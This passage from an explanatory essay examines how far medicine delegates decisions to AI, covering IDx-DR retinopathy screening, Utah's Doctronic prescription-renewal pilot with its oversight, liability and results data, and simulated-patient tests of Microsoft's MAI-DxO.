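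At the trial's rate of disease, about three-quarters of the patients the software refers would have retinopathy, as would about 4% of those it clears. Whether that is good enough depends on the care patients would otherwise get. Suppose 238 of a clinic's 1,000 diabetes patients have the disease, half of all patients see a specialist, and the specialist never misses a case. The specialist finds 119 cases. If the clinic tests everyone with IDx-DR instead, it finds about 199 (238 × 0.961 × 0.872). The software is less accurate than the specialist but finds more cases because it tests twice as many patients.

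*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that IDx-DR's sensitivity in a Dutch diabetes program depended on the grading standard. Three retinal specialists graded patients' photographs by two sets of criteria, and the sensitivity was 91% by one and 68% by the other. The same review describes a Spanish system, NaIA-RD, that family doctors used as an aid in a study of more than 42,000 patients. Used autonomously, the system cut clinicians' workload more than fourfold without missing any sight-threatening disease.

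### Why clinics might not buy it

The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, so a family doctor who uses it does not take on the legal risk of software she cannot check. In 2021 the American Medical Association, which maintains the codes US doctors use to bill insurers, added code 92229 for retinal imaging with autonomous analysis, so a clinic can bill for the test even if no doctor has read the images.

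Use of AI to detect diabetic retinopathy nevertheless stayed low. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found about 15,000 claims for it between January 2018 and June 2023. The database doesn't cover every American, but even if it captured only one test in ten, the total would be about 150,000 tests in a country where about 38 million people have diabetes. The manufacturer has reported that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but that doesn't show how often they use it.

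The signature rule and the doctor's liability cannot explain this, because neither applies, but cost might. Suppose the camera and software cost a clinic $12,000 a year, and it keeps $25 from each test after paying for staff time. It needs 480 tests a year to break even. A doctor with 2,000 patients, a tenth of whom have diabetes, could do 200 and would lose $7,000. Someone also has to learn to take the photographs and fit them into a short visit, whereas doctors are used to referring patients to an eye specialist, which costs the clinic almost nothing.

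Doubts about accuracy may also play a part, given the Dutch results. Neither the claims nor Claude's usage logs can separate these causes. But high costs and settled habits would keep use low even if the software were perfect.

The family doctors who decide whether to use the software are also not the experts Breunig had in mind. Most of them don't grade retinal images, so they would be handing over a task they already send to someone else. Eye specialists could judge the software's work, but they don't make the decision and could lose appointments because of it.

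### What Utah waived

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Under a 2024 law, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules so that a company can test a product. In October 2025, the office and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic that can be extended once. Doctronic's service was open to patients by January 2026.

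A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The AI checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in her health. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, for a $4 fee. Otherwise it passes the request to a physician. It may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

Under the waiver in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. It also will not discipline a clinician who is named as the prescriber on a renewal the AI decided, as long as the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. A renewal can therefore carry a doctor's name, but unlike a lawyer's signature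 on a brief, the name does not certify that the person looked into the matter. Patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic is exempt from the usual requirement that telehealth providers keep a medical record for each patient.

The AI is allowed to renew about 190 common medicines, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list excludes controlled substances (such as opioid painkillers and ADHD stimulants), injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The state says it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a physician's blog post, points out that the list includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which require blood tests for safe use.

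### How much physicians check

Under the agreement, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, the next 1,000 afterward, and 5% to 10% a month from then on. Medical Economics (2026) reports a stricter rule that requires prior review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The drug list has nine classes, so if the rule uses those classes, physicians would have to approve 2,250 renewals before the AI could work alone on all nine. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

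The size of these samples limits what they can show. If physicians check n renewals and find no serious error, the true error rate e could still be as high as the value that solves

(1 − e)^n = 0.05,

which is about 3/n. With 250 clean reviews, the rate could still be 1.2%, and with 1,250 it could be 0.24%. In the first section's worked example, a professional could leave a $50,000 task unread only if the AI was right 99.92% of the time. Showing that would take about 3,750 reviews without an error.

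The FDA authorized IDx-DR only after it met accuracy targets in a trial, while Doctronic started its refill service with patients and planned to check it as it went. In an earlier study of 500 urgent-care visits, the top diagnosis from Doctronic's AI matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But that study tested diagnosis, not refills, and company staff helped write it. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission for the refill service (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)).

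### Insurance and liability

Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but it told patients in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. In its May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the medical board, lists updated terms among the improvements to the pilot.

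It is not clear how much changed. According to Nonalgorithmic, researchers reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* at the end of August that the terms still capped damages, required individual arbitration and denied any physician–patient relationship. They counted five parties who might share responsibility for a bad renewal, including the patient who had accepted the terms. Removing the signature requirement in Utah left open who would be responsible, whereas IDx-DR's maker took on the liability itself.

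### Objections from medical bodies

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the service opened, and they argued that each refill is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect. A patient who keeps renewing without that check may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, had already told Fortune (2026) that medicine involves "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers.

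The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that the pilot was operating safely because a physician was still approving every renewal. This answered the board's objection only for the first phase, since the board was worried about renewals without a physician, which the later phases are meant to allow.

The May memorandum makes a better case by comparing the AI with how refills happen now. Covering clinicians often approve them from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the last quantity dispensed, without the prescriber's authorization. If this is the alternative, a doctor's approval may add less safety than the board's letter suggests. But the memorandum acknowledges that pharmacists and emergency doctors have other information,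 such as from a conversation or an examination, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

The office decided not to require access to a patient's health record for renewal, partly because 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video visit, and note why any decline. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers consider the lack of records a basic flaw, since "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see".

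### Published results

The state published data from the first five months in May. Converted to a base of 100 requests, they look like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and the physician wanted more information | 6 |
| AI passed the case on and the physician agreed it should | 19 |
| AI passed the case on and the physician thought it overcautious | 9 |

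The first physician approved 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, but Doctronic publicizes an agreement rate of 97%. To reach that figure, the company sent the disputed cases to a second physician and counted the AI as right if either physician approved, a rule that can only raise the rate. Still, the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputes, which suggests that much of the disagreement was ordinary variation between doctors.

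These physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI did not learn that a patient's kidneys were failing, the physician probably would not have known either, and both would have approved the renewal. The American College of Physicians (2026) therefore argued that agreement rates alone cannot show that the system is safe, and asked for independent evidence of what it misses.

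Nonalgorithmic summarizes later figures from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. This is hard to reconcile with the 72% approval rate in the first five months, unless many requests ended before the AI made a decision, for example because the drug was not on the list. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and both physicians disagreed with the AI on these. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2% of its completed renewals.

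Doctronic reports no adverse events in 600 renewals. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to one in 200, and it counts only events that somebody reported.

The published figures cover agreement, escalation and safety flags, but not whether patients missed fewer doses, stayed healthier or spent less, or how many renewals reached a pharmacy without a physician's prior approval. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the state had no robust evidence of benefit and had left most outcome measures for later phases. In July, physicians were still reviewing every refill. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state.

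The state has tightened the pilot in some ways. In May it proposed dropping the heart rhythm drug flecainide, requiring screening questions about bleeding before refills of blood thinners, and requiring a recent blood test for one diuretic. According to the slides, one drug did come off the list. In October Utah also added three pilots, including one in which AI issues first-time acne prescriptions (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had warned of similar "scope creep", though she was discussing changes that vendors make to a tool after its adoption (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*).

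The waiver would work better as a natural experiment if researchers could compare patients who gained access with similar patients who didn't. They could track missed doses and hospital visits for drugs on and off the list, in Utah and in a neighboring state, before and after January 2026. But a few hundred renewals are far too small a number to affect statewide figures. People who choose the service differ from those who don't, so comparing users with everyone else would be misleading.

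The pilot is weak evidence of what experts will delegate, because the state and the company decided to hand over the task, and patients decide whether to use the service. Most of the licensing board wanted to stop the pilot. A rise in AI renewals in Utah would look like growing delegation even if no physician there trusted the AI more.

### Tests on simulated patients

Medical AI looks much better in direct tests. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October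 2026).

An earlier Microsoft paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explains how such a simulation works. The researchers turned 304 published cases into step-by-step encounters. The physician or AI starts with a short summary, and a second model, the gatekeeper, has the rest of the case and reveals each finding only when asked. The score reflects both accuracy and the cost of visits and tests. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose the next question.

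This is a harder and more realistic test than a multiple-choice exam, and a gap of 47 points is too large to dismiss. The physicians were generalists, who would normally refer such unusual patients to a specialist, so the medical system as a whole would score higher than their 36%. The lack of specialists matters less for the emergency cases, where the AI still led by 33 points.

Even so, the scores aren't enough to decide whether to let the AI act alone. The gatekeeper answers every question from a complete file, but a real patient may forget that she stopped taking a drug, and nobody may have run the blood test that would show the problem. Critics of the Utah pilot worry most about this kind of missing information. Published cases also end in a known diagnosis, while many real patients have nothing seriously wrong, and an AI that is good at diagnosing rare diseases might order tests they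 don't need. Doctors also catch many of their own mistakes when a patient comes back a week later feeling worse, which a simulated patient can't do.

The scores compare an AI alone with a physician who has no AI. Patients with very hard cases should prefer the AI if those were the only choices, but a clinic can also have a physician review the AI's diagnosis. Neither score measures how often the physician would catch the 17% of answers that are wrong or reject a correct one. In the chest X-ray experiment, AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, so researchers need to test physicians and AI together.

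Another *Science* study, published in April 2026, used real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel hospital in Boston. Researchers graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission, and the model matched and often outperformed doctors (Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026)). Using real cases partly answers the objection about artificial ones. But the hospital had already treated the patients, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if the model had been in charge.

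The decisions that regulators have so far let AI make without a clinician's approval are narrower than the ones in these tests. IDx-DR decides whether to refer someone, and Doctronic's AI extends a treatment that a clinician has already chosen. Both pass doubtful cases to a person. Regulators chose these tasks because they seemed limited and relatively safe. This fits the first section's model, in which the harm from an error matters as much as the AI's accuracy. AI's largest measured advantage over physicians is in diagnosing very hard cases, where a wrong answer can be far more harmful than an unnecessary referral.
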